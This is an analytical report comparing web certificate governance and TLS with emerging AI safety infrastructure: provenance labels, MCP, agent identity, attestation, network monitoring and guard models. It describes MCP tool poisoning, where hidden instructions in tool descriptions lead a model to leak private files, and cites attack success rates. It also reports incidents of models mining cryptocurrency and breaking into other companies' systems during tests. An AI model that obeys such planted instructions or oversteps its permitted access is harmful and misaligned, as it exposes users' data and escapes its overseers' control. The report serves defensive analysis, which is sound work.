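The written rules come from the CA/Browser Forum, where CAs and browser makers vote separately. A proposal passes if at least two thirds of the voting CAs and more than half of the voting browser makers support it. Formally, a little over a third of the voting CAs can therefore block any proposal.

In September 2019, Google proposed cutting the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but 20 certificate authorities (CAs) voted against and only 11 for, so the proposal failed. Five months later, Apple announced that Safari would reject any certificate issued from September 2020 that lasted longer than 398 days. No website owner wants a certificate that fails on every iPhone, so the CAs had to comply, and the other big browser makers soon adopted the same limit.

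CAs must follow the Forum's rules because root-store owners require it of every CA on their lists. An owner can also add its own conditions at any time, and a CA must comply or leave. The Forum's votes are still useful because browser makers learn from them what CAs can manage, and everyone gets one document to follow. But the mutual dependence that Grindal and colleagues describe is lopsided, because every commercial CA needs to be in Chrome's root store, while a browser maker can do without any particular CA.

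When Apple proposed a much larger cut in 2025, the vote was 29 to 0, with five CAs abstaining. Some CAs had presumably concluded that they would face the shorter limits however they voted. Many also sell software that automates renewal.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | How long a CA may reuse a domain check | Certificates a site needs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 1 |
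| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 2 |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 4 |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 8 |

Supporters of short lifetimes argued that the information in a certificate may stop being true, for instance when a domain changes hands. Cancelling a certificate has never worked well, because browsers usually load the page anyway if the CA's cancellation server doesn't respond, and an attacker on the network can block the response. Let's Encrypt shut down its cancellation server in 2025. A short lifetime limits the damage even if the browser never checks whether the certificate was cancelled.

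This benefit can be small. DigiNotar's intruder obtained the forged Google certificate on 10 July 2011. With a 47-day limit, it would have expired on 26 August, sparing Iranian users only the last three days of the attack. Opponents also had a point about the burden of frequent renewal, since plenty of older network equipment can't renew certificates automatically and a missed renewal takes a site offline.

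The better argument for short certificate lifetimes is that they push people to automate, which is why Let's Encrypt's certificates last 90 days. A site that can replace its certificate automatically can also do so in an emergency. Entrust had asked for delays partly because its customers couldn't replace their certificates this way.

### Governments and the root store

Some governments have wanted a place in this system. In July 2019, internet providers in Kazakhstan told customers to install a government root certificate on their devices. This would let the state impersonate any website to those users and read their traffic. Certificate Transparency didn't protect them, because browsers don't require log promises for certificates issued under a root that the device's owner has added. The government stopped the interception within weeks and described it as a test. In August, Google, Mozilla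 and Apple blocked the certificate anyway, even for people who had installed it on purpose, and they blocked a second attempt in 2020.

The European Union turned to legislation, with a much more respectable purpose. Article 45 of its eIDAS regulation, as amended in 2024, requires browsers to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which state who legally owns a site, and to show the owner's identity to the user. The certificates come from CAs that a member state has approved.

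Supporters wanted customers to know which company they were dealing with, something an ordinary certificate doesn't show. Chrome and Firefox had moved company names out of the address bar in 2019, after finding that users hardly noticed them. Many in Europe also disliked that a few browser makers, nearly all American, decided which European CAs could do business. Google was in an especially odd position, since it runs a CA and also makes the most popular browser.

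About 500 researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, and Mozilla and EFF campaigned against it. They pointed out that Article 45 would let one member state approve a CA whose certificates every browser in the EU would have to accept for every website. A state that abused this could intercept traffic far outside its borders. They also feared that the draft would stop browser makers from adding safeguards such as Certificate Transparency, or from removing a bad CA without a government's consent.

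Lawmakers addressed some of this in the final text. A recital (an explanatory passage with less legal weight than an article) leaves browser makers free to decide how they secure and encrypt web traffic. One way to comply is to let a site keep its ordinary certificate for encryption and add a separate qualified one that only identifies the owner. A bad state-approved CA could then mislead users about a company's name but not read their traffic. Browser makers may take precautions against particular certificates if they have "substantiated concerns" about security, but they must report this to the authorities, who can ask them to reverse it.

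That exception would probably have covered DigiNotar. It's less clear that it would cover Entrust, which had no known breach and was dropped over years of broken promises. The Fina case also gives the critics some support, because Fina was on the EU's list of approved providers while three of the four big root-store owners didn't trust it. But the critics' preferred system gives a CA no way to appeal if a browser maker treats it unfairly. A government that mandated AI safety certificates would also have to decide who can remove a bad certifier.

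### Replacing the cryptography

TLS lets browsers and servers switch to new methods, but the switch has often been slow. Researchers showed in 2005 that SHA-1 was weaker than it should be, but the main browsers didn't stop accepting it in ordinary certificates until 2017. When engineers tested TLS 1.3, some network equipment broke connections because it didn't recognise the new version number, so they disguised the protocol's opening message as one from TLS 1.2.

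In response, Google's engineers made Chrome insert meaningless options at random into its opening messages. A server that can't handle unfamiliar options now fails at once, and its maker has to fix it. Otherwise the problem would surface years later, when somebody needed to add a real option.

The largest replacement so far is a response to quantum computers. A big enough one could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve methods, which do similar jobs with much shorter keys. No such machine exists, but an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once one does. Engineers therefore replaced the key exchange first. The usual method runs a classic elliptic-curve exchange, X25519, alongside a new one, ML-KEM, and combines both results into the shared secret, so an attacker has to break both. The browser's half of the exchange grows from 32 to 1,216 bytes.

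Browser makers turned on post-quantum key exchange by default in updates, much as they had with other changes. By late October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic handled by Cloudflare used it.

Signatures are harder because the new ones are much larger. The handshake that opens each new connection typically carries about five signatures and two public keys, including those for the certificates and the log promises. With P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, these take about 450 bytes. With ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the main post-quantum replacement, they take 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312, or 14,724 bytes.

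The proposed solution borrows from Certificate Transparency. In a scheme called Merkle Tree Certificates, the CA puts a large batch of certificates into one hash tree and signs only the top. A browser that already has the signed top hash needs the site's key, one signature and a short proof that the certificate is in the tree. Together these take about 4,700 bytes, even with a 30-hash proof. A certificate outside the tree doesn't work, so publication is no longer a separate step. Google expects CAs to offer these certificates very early in 2027, and most other major browser makers have announced support.

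### The warning of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said in a joint statement that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that, for now, recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They still wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly.

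The agencies didn't name the companies or the algorithms. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that they also didn't say how much security the algorithms had lost or what an attack would cost.

The NSA published a separate, more urgent message that day, telling owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. In it, the agency called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026). Both messages can be right. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) suggests that an attack may exist but cost so much that few organisations could afford it yet.

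Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, tried to work out from the NSA's technical guidance which algorithms were affected. The NSA told operators to look for certain methods, including P-256 and a relative of X25519, but not RSA or the larger curve P-384. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed. He also thought the attack ran on ordinary computers, since the NSA mentioned no advance in quantum computing.

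Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred P-384 and RSA in its older guidance and might have issued the same list without any discovery. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) also notes that none of the listed methods had been approved for national security systems and that the NSA didn't call any of them broken.

The next day, Google set a March 2027 deadline for P-256 keys in Chrome but gave no reason for choosing that curve, according to Martin (2026) in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate*. Chrome had gone years without acting on the older NSA guidance, so the sudden deadline makes Valsorda's reading more likely. The security writer Bruce Schneier also said he had heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographer's sense, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cloudflare's chief executive,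 whose company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too.

A weak CA key is more dangerous than a weak key on one website. Anyone can get the public half of a CA's key, and an attacker who could calculate the private half from it could sign certificates for any site without breaking into anything. The logs might not expose this, because most of them also sign their promises with P-256, and the attacker could forge those promises. Valsorda and Hurst both stress that adding a stronger CA key doesn't help while browsers still accept the weak one. Chrome therefore has to reject the old keys, no matter how many sites have already moved.

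Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the discoveries, said in a joint statement on 5 December that they would move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They have restricted access to the findings and won't publish their methods. The NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technology officer called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

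Separately, Anthropic published research on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Sabin reports that outside cryptographers judged the new method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), assessed the research and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Still, Anthropic said the work lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattices those standards use. If Valsorda is right about X25519, the combined key exchange already depends mostly on its lattice half, and X25519 would give much less protection if that half proved unexpectedly weak.

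AI can also reveal weaknesses in a method before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, but affects no system in use. Cryptographers had other signature schemes to fall back on, but a developer whose safety filter fails may have no tested replacement.

Official deadlines are later than Chrome's. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange and until 2031 for signatures, with the rest due by 2035. Hurst doubts that such dates will be enough on their own. The US government told its agencies to sign their domain names with DNSSEC by December 2009, but some federal domains are still unsigned. The browser makers Apple, Google and Microsoft were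 among the eight companies that publicly backed the government's call.

Soghoian worries that a rushed upgrade could take important systems down. He also objects that so much of the information comes from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. He points to a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed to get a first look at any later findings. Website owners replacing their P-256 certificates this winter have to take the reason on trust, whereas anyone could check the case against WoSign or Symantec in the public logs.

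## 2021 to 2026: Protocols AI companies already share

Signals passed between systems are the kind of AI safety layer most like TLS. Rival AI companies have already agreed on several common formats for these signals, but the protocol that spread fastest had little to do with safety.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials are signed records of a file's origin and history, attached to the file. Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, formed the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021 to develop them, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The coalition now has hundreds of members, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok.

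A camera that supports the standard does the following when someone takes a photo:

1. It writes a set of statements, called assertions, about itself and about what it did, such as "created".
2. It computes a hash of the image and adds that as another assertion. Anyone who later changes the image will get a different hash.
3. It lists the assertions in a "claim" and signs the claim with a private key.
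4. It packs all of this into a "manifest" and embeds the manifest in the photo.

An AI image generator can do the same, with an assertion that AI made the picture. If someone then edits the file in software that supports the standard, the software adds its own manifest, which refers to the earlier one.

These signatures use the same type of certificate as the web, but C2PA (2025) keeps its own list of trusted CAs instead of using the browsers' lists. A company whose camera or software meets C2PA's requirements gets a certificate from a CA on that list. A validator, the program that checks a file, follows the signatures up to the list, much as a browser does with its root store. C2PA launched its certification programme in late 2025 and froze an earlier, interim list on 1 January 2026. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* notes that the public Verify tool was still using the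 interim list.

TLS proves who is at the other end of a live connection, but a photo may need checking decades after its certificate has expired. The camera or software can therefore get a signed timestamp from a third party, as evidence that the signature was made while the certificate was valid. Without a timestamp, the label stops passing the check once the certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image from a pilot scheme run by Arizona's Secretary of State, which passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed. By comparison, US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months.

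The larger difference from TLS is that a missing manifest gives a viewer little reason for suspicion, much like a missing signature on an email. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls a manifest evidence "when present and silent when absent", and notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove it.

The incentives also differ between the two uses of the label. A news photographer wants people to know that a picture came from a real camera, just as a bank wants its certificate. Someone passing off a fake as real wants to remove the "made with AI" label, and can do so by taking a screenshot. So the standard works better for confirming that pictures are genuine than for exposing fakes.

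AI marks can also end up on genuine pictures. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *AB 2713* (2026) describes how a user can feed a real photo into an AI system and get it back unaltered except for a watermark. Anyone embarrassed by a photo could use this to cast doubt on it.

### A camera that signed a fake

Nikon brought Content Credentials to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, with news organisations particularly in mind. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack found a way around them. The camera's multiple exposure mode could merge an unsigned picture with a new photo and sign the result as authentic (PetaPixel, *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue*, 2025). Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, and Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture.

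The camera correctly signed a false statement, much as DigiNotar's servers did in 2011. Nobody had stolen a key or broken any cryptography. DigiNotar's intruder had to break into a guarded network, but a camera's owner can experiment on it at home for as long as he likes. A standard that puts signing keys in millions of cameras and phones has to withstand attempts by many people like Horshack, most of whom won't report what they find.

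The repair was also harder than on the web. Nikon told customers in September that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued for the service, so honest photographers lost the proof attached to their pictures too. Cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service. The available validators didn't check for revoked certificates by default, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). When Horshack forced them to check, his forgeries failed validation.

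Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they found that Adobe's validator still reported a forged image from the camera as valid. Another certified validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA makes checking for revocation optional to protect privacy, since asking a certificate authority about a certificate can reveal what someone is looking at. It also forbids the use of downloadable lists of revoked certificates, though the team considers these lists more private than live queries.

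Browsers have never been good at checking revocation either, but browser makers removed DigiNotar with an update. No company can do that for every program that reads Content Credentials. Short-lived certificates, the web's other remedy, don't help much when a label has to outlive its certificate. Timestamps may make things worse, because they let a validator accept a signature that predates the revocation without checking with the CA. That is right for a genuine photo, but a forgery made before anyone noticed the flaw would also pass.

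The team also found that Google's Pixel 10 Pro stored a photo's location in a part of the file that the signature didn't cover. When the researchers changed the location, a certified validator displayed the false one. They blame C2PA's certification programme, which they say relies largely on companies' own reports and doesn't examine the product or its code. C2PA says the programme allows third-party testing.

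Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that the standard fails five security goals. This is a little harsh, since C2PA claimed only two of those goals and the team added the other three. Still, most people would expect a system that proves where photos come from to detect a revoked camera. C2PA adopted some of the team's suggestions in January 2026 but none in the next version, in April.

### Do platforms show the labels?

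Most people will never open a validator, so they will see the labels only if social media platforms read and display them. Several groups have uploaded AI-made pictures and videos to test whether platforms do this. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, ran two rounds of tests. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) tested files from ten AI tools.

| Test | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
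|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One OpenAI video on eight platforms | 1 of 8, in a description users had to open |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 (33%) |
| Indicator, 2026 | Over 200 files on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on up to four platforms | 36 of 59 (61%) |

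Labelling has probably improved, but the tests differ too much to show by how much. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images in Indicator's second round and 14 of 17 files in the September test. Indicator used only Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and Meta didn't seem to be attaching Content Credentials to its own AI images at the time. The upload device also affected the result.

In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried a signal that free tools could detect, so the platforms missed labels they could have read. They also removed most of the signed data on upload, as all eight platforms had in the Post's test. The invisible watermarks that Google and OpenAI put into the picture itself survived. C2PA allows a watermark to hold an identifier that leads to a stored copy of the manifest, so software can recover the manifest after a platform has removed it.

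The results were worse for posts that other people had made. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts and examined 500 of them by hand. Among posts found through search terms such as "war" and "flood", they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small, and the team classified posts cautiously, so it may have missed the most convincing fakes. The data also don't show why the labels were missing. People who post deceptive videos may remove the signals first, or choose tools that don't add them.

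Google and Meta sit on C2PA's steering committee, make AI image generators and own three of the biggest platforms, so they are in a better position to enforce this standard than browser makers were with HTTPS in 2014. But that position is of limited use if they would rather not enforce it. Google had few reasons to want unencrypted websites, whereas a platform that earns money from attention may earn less if it labels AI posts well. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with posts labelled as AI.

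### Laws that require marking

Legislators have begun to apply the missing pressure. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Those who use AI to make deepfakes must visibly disclose it. Systems already on the market got four extra months to comply. A voluntary EU code published in June recommends marking output with both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

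The Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, which could cover a large share of those who post deepfakes. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It lists labels among the measures large platforms could take to reduce risks, but doesn't require them.

California goes further, because it regulates the platforms directly. Since August its law has required AI providers with more than a million monthly users to embed a hidden mark and offer a free detection tool. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) adds duties for others:

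- From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must look for provenance data in widely adopted formats and show it to users. They may not knowingly strip it out, as far as that is technically feasible.
- From the same date, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer ones that don't mark their output.
- Cameras and phones first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must embed provenance data by default.

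The law bans the stripping that the tests found. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only the days, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is very little for a company like Meta. It would owe much more if the court counted each stripped video.

The download rule is harder to enforce, because someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can often remove the code that adds the mark. Neither the EU nor California requires platforms to refuse unmarked files, so a missing label will mean nothing for now. The rule for cameras might eventually change that. If most new photos carried a signature, an unsigned one would begin to look odd, as an unencrypted page did by 2018. This will take many years, since people keep their cameras and old photos for a long time.

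### A protocol that rivals adopted quickly

AI companies moved much faster when a standard made their products better. In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for an AI model to use outside software such as a calendar or a database. Connecting ten AI applications to 100 tools could otherwise require 1,000 separate connectors. With MCP, each application and each tool supports the protocol once, for a total of 110 implementations.

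The owner of a tool runs a program called an MCP server. An AI application connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. The server sends back each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the tool needs, and the application passes this information to the model. When the model generates a request to use a tool, the application sends it to the server and gives the model the result.

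OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced its support the next month. That December, Anthropic handed MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software projects. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026 (Nalley, 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had jointly developed an extension that lets tools display forms and dashboards inside a chat, and both ChatGPT and Claude supported it. MCP went from one company's project to a neutral body in about thirteen months, while SSL took about four years to get from Hickman's draft to TLS 1.0.

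This fits what Thaler and Aboba found about successful protocols. A developer that supported MCP immediately gained access to tools other people had built, whether or not its competitors joined, but adding a filter against weapons advice brings a developer no such benefit.

Like the web, MCP also added security late. Its first version had no standard way for a server to check what a user had authorised, and Anthropic added one in March 2025. When one website asks for access to a user's account on another, its developer has normally registered with the other site beforehand. MCP lets applications and servers connect without this step, so an attacker can still trick a user into granting access to the wrong party. Nalley lists several remedies in progress, including registries of trusted servers and tests of whether software follows the specification.

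A more unusual weakness is "tool poisoning", in which a malicious server hides an instruction in a tool's description. The model reads the description as text, so the hidden instruction can direct it to read the user's private files and include them in the request. The user may see only a harmless name like "weather". TLS doesn't prevent this because it only secures the connection and verifies the server's identity.

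*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan et al., 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%, or roughly 100 servers. If 5.5% of servers were poisoned, someone who connected ten at random would have a 43% chance of including at least one poisoned server. But people mostly choose well-known servers, which are probably safer, and automated scanners raise false alarms.

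*MCPTox* (Wang et al., 2025) tested whether models follow such instructions, using 45 real servers and 353 of their tools. It ran more than 1,300 malicious cases against 20 models. The attack succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and every model refused fewer than 3% of cases. AI companies have since replaced these models, and current ones may resist better. But any improvement would come from the models, since MCP only carries the text.

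Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) argue in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that each interface that extends what an agent can do also gives attackers another way in. They want developers to design safety and capability together. MCP's history suggests this is hard when a protocol can win adoption on usefulness alone.

A shared format makes some safety work easier because all tool requests look alike, so one monitor can in principle inspect requests from any company's model. Companies agree less on a format for messages between agents. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2026) describes three more protocols alongside MCP, with overlapping purposes.

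### Proving whose agent it is

A website that receives an order from an AI agent may want to know who runs the agent and whether it is really acting for a customer. Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers are developing at the IETF, addresses the first question. The company behind an agent publishes a public key on its website, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The receiving site fetches the public key and checks the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests this way. The scheme relies on TLS to prove that the key came from the company's website.

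Agent identity has an advantage over labels on pictures because many websites already block unknown bots or make them solve puzzles. A site can therefore block unsigned agents without blocking its human customers, and an honest company benefits from signing its agents because they get in. Network companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic for millions of sites, could apply such a rule widely.

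A signature doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. If a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket and a poisoned tool causes it to buy gift cards instead, the signature on the order is still genuine. The shop would also need proof of what the user authorised, specific enough to rule out the gift cards. The Agentic AI Foundation has a working group on identity and trust, meant to address how agents prove their identity and how humans stay involved.

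### Evidence from the hardware

Even a trustworthy company can be wrong about what is running on its servers, and its customers can't inspect them directly. Attestation lets customers check the software using evidence signed by the server's processor. The chip holds a private key that only its maker could have certified. It hashes the software that the server loads, then signs the hashes together with a fresh random number from the customer. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hashes match the expected software.

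AMD, Intel, Microsoft, the security company OPAQUE and the Technology Innovation Institute developed TRACE to give such evidence a common form. The Linux Foundation (2026) took it over in August. A TRACE record is a signed file that describes the attested software and hardware, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools an agent used. A company can show it to a customer or regulator, whichever cloud the agent ran on.

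This could help with the gap in safety audits that Tang described, where outsiders can't confirm that the audited system is the one in use. An auditor could publish the hash of the model it tested, and customers could check that a server was running a model with that hash. But any update would change the hash, so a developer that releases new versions every few weeks would need a new audit each time, or a rule about which changes don't need one.

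The chip maker's role here is much like a certificate authority's, and attackers have found ways to bypass it. In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from Intel and AMD systems by tapping the memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which is reassuring for a company that fears outside hackers. But a regulator who wants proof that an AI company is following a rule can't rely on that barrier, because the company owns the servers and could carry out the attack itself.

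TRACE had nearly 135,000 downloads in its first ten weeks, according to the Linux Foundation. Download counts are a weak measure of use, because automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly. Its five developers didn't include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Nvidia, whose chips run much of today's AI. For now, TRACE looks more like a product for businesses with confidential data than a way to oversee frontier developers.

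### A standard form for risks

In *Position*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler tool, a file that describes an AI system's risks in a form other software can read. They compare it to a nutrition label. The same model can count as high-risk in one country and low-risk in another, so the file would list the model's risk class under each law. Regulators would still set their own thresholds but would apply them to the same facts.

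The minimum version would have a developer report at least one measure of bias, the energy used in training and operation, and the sources of its data, with hashes of the datasets. The team responds to the objection that standards slow innovation and favour big companies by saying that conflicting national rules already do both.

That reply is fair about paperwork, but none of the three subjects covers misuse or dangerous capabilities, the main worry about frontier models. A developer allowed to choose its measure of bias can also choose the one on which it does best. The team points out that ISO 27001, an existing security standard, governs how an organisation works, while the team's manifest would have to describe a model's unpredictable output. A regulator could use software to check quickly that the manifest is complete, but the software could not confirm that the answers are true.

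### Could the network keep watch?

The schemes so far depend on the AI company to attach or produce something. CircleID's *AI Duties Are Being Written but the Protocol Layer Is Missing*, by Justin Philip Flores, argues for using the network instead. It starts with the AI incidents of 2026. At Alibaba, an ordinary firewall raised the alarm when a model began mining cryptocurrency. Anthropic took about three months to discover that its models had broken into other companies' systems during tests, though the logs were on its own servers.

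Flores wants to copy what email providers did about spam. A mail server can check whether a message came from the domain it names, follow that domain's instructions for messages that fail the check, and send the domain summary reports. Large providers made this nearly compulsory by rejecting or filtering mail from senders who didn't comply. Flores wants governments to do the same for AI by requiring a similar protocol from anyone who sells AI services to the state or offers them to children. He has written a draft of the protocol for the IETF, and he discloses that he has an interest in its adoption.

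Network records show which machine contacted which, when, and how much data passed. They would reveal a model that suddenly sends data to an unfamiliar server or tries to reach a mining service. They are also useful to an outside investigator because the model didn't write them.

They reveal much less about content, partly because of the success of TLS. A device in the middle of the network can detect that a child's phone exchanged data with a chatbot company, but encryption hides the rest. To read the conversation, the device would have to impersonate the company using a certificate installed on the phone, as Kazakhstan's government tried to do to its citizens. The alternative is to check messages before encryption or after decryption, which would require the company to cooperate or the user to run the checking software. Flores accepts that firewalls can't recognise a chatbot that urges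 a child not to confide in her parents, and would put the check at the point of delivery. The protocol would only carry the check, though, and the check itself is the hard part.

A user who runs an open-weight model on his own computer may produce no network traffic, and an agent that misuses a service it is allowed to use may produce traffic that looks normal.

The comparison with email also fails for reputation. Mail providers identify bad senders largely from recipients' reports of unwanted messages. A lonely teenager is unlikely to report a chatbot for being too affectionate, and a man who asked for help with a poison won't report the answer. Reputation scores based on user reports would therefore be most accurate for harms that annoy users.

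The incidents only partly support the case for a new protocol. Alibaba's firewall belonged to the company that ran the model, and it worked without any shared standard. Anthropic had the records but hadn't looked at them, much as nobody noticed Fina's certificates in the public logs for 18 months. A rule requiring companies to review their existing logs within days would have addressed that failure more directly, and it could start before anyone agrees on a format.

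## 2022 to 2026: Testing whether one safety control can serve many models

The protocols that AI companies share carry messages without screening them. A guard model usually does the screening. This second AI model checks whether the main model's inputs or outputs break a written policy. Most guard models need only the text, so in principle the same one could screen any company's model. This makes guard models a good test of whether a safety control can become a shared layer.

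### How a guard model works

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the application first passes it to the guard, which returns a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", often with a category of harm. If the message passes, the application sends it to the main model, then runs the answer through the guard before showing it to the user. The guard only classifies text, and the developer chooses whether the application responds to a verdict by refusing, recording the event or doing nothing.

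Early moderation services used simpler classifiers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers trained them on thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe. The classifiers inferred the policy from these examples alone, so developers had to retrain them whenever the policy changed.

In 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a language model that anyone could download, trained to check another model's inputs and outputs for unsafe content. Google, Nvidia, Alibaba and others later released their own guard models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a written policy as input along with the content to be checked. A gaming forum can write a rule about posts that discuss cheating, see how the guard applies it, and reword the rule without retraining the model.

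The new guard is flexible, but OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it. The guard is also slow and takes a lot of computing power to run. In some of OpenAI's recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used up to 16% of all computing. By comparison, TLS added a negligible computing load by the time most websites adopted it.

### Too many lists of hazards

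Developers can share a guard only if they agree on what it should look for. The best-known attempt to define this comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presents the consortium's test of how chatbots respond to dangerous requests in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crimes. According to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*, the test has 24,000 prompts. Half are public, for practice, and half are secret, so that developers can't train their models on the official test. A group of AI models judges the answers, and each chatbot gets a grade. The test covers English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development.

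The grades are partly relative. "Very Good" means somewhat better than a reference system. This avoids having to define how safe is safe enough, but a different reference system could produce different grades. MLCommons later tested 39 systems and graded three "Very Good" and none "Excellent". It withheld their names, so the results don't help customers choose between them. None of the 39 did better when testers tried to get round its safeguards, and no developer has yet built safeguards that are impossible to get round.

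Other organisations categorise the same risks differently. Google's ShieldGemma guards check for four kinds of harm. The network company Cisco lists 25 in Chang, Saade and colleagues' *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which also says that "AI safety" has no consistent definition. The report compares Cisco's framework with four rivals' on seven points and gives full marks only to Cisco's. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) compared its own guard with ten others, but because the guards used different categories, it could test only whether they recognised a risk, not whether they named the right one.

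Every certificate authority on the web certifies the same fact in the same format, whereas safety guards use different hazard lists. A table could probably translate between the lists, but guards are also poor at assigning categories. In one comparison, a guard called PolyGuard was among the best at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, yet it scored only 17% at naming the type of harm, perhaps partly because its categories didn't match the test's. A regulator who added up incidents by category from several companies' guards would get unreliable totals.

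Companies may find it easier to share policies that each developer can edit. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* offered ready-made policies on six subjects, including graphic violence and dangerous challenges. OpenAI wrote them with advice from outside groups and released them for anyone to use. It admits that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and it urges developers to adapt the policies because every application has its own risks. A standard built this way would specify how a guard reads a policy but let each developer choose the policy. Developers could then swap one guard for another, but a product could meet the standard and still have a useless policy.

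### How guards compare across models and languages

Researchers usually rate guards by their F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so both must be high for a guard to score well.

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark unrelated to the attestation format of the same name, tested 18 guards on the reasoning and answers that each of four models wrote in response to 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. Three other AI models voted on what was unsafe, and people settled cases where no model in the majority could quote supporting evidence.

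The guards' average F1 was 76% on prompts, 71% on final answers and 66% on reasoning. Most developers train their guards to judge prompts and final answers, not the reasoning in between, which can contain dangerous details even when the answer is a refusal. A standard guard would need updating whenever models start producing a new kind of output. On prompts, the best guard missed 9.6% of unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. Nearly all the guards did better in Chinese than in English, but the two languages had different prompts, and the Chinese ones may have been easier.

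Four of the guards also produce explanations for their verdicts, and Wu and colleagues checked whether these identified the right words. The best guard's explanations overlapped with the reference evidence by less than 15%. An auditor would learn little from such explanations, even though the guard's verdicts may often be right.

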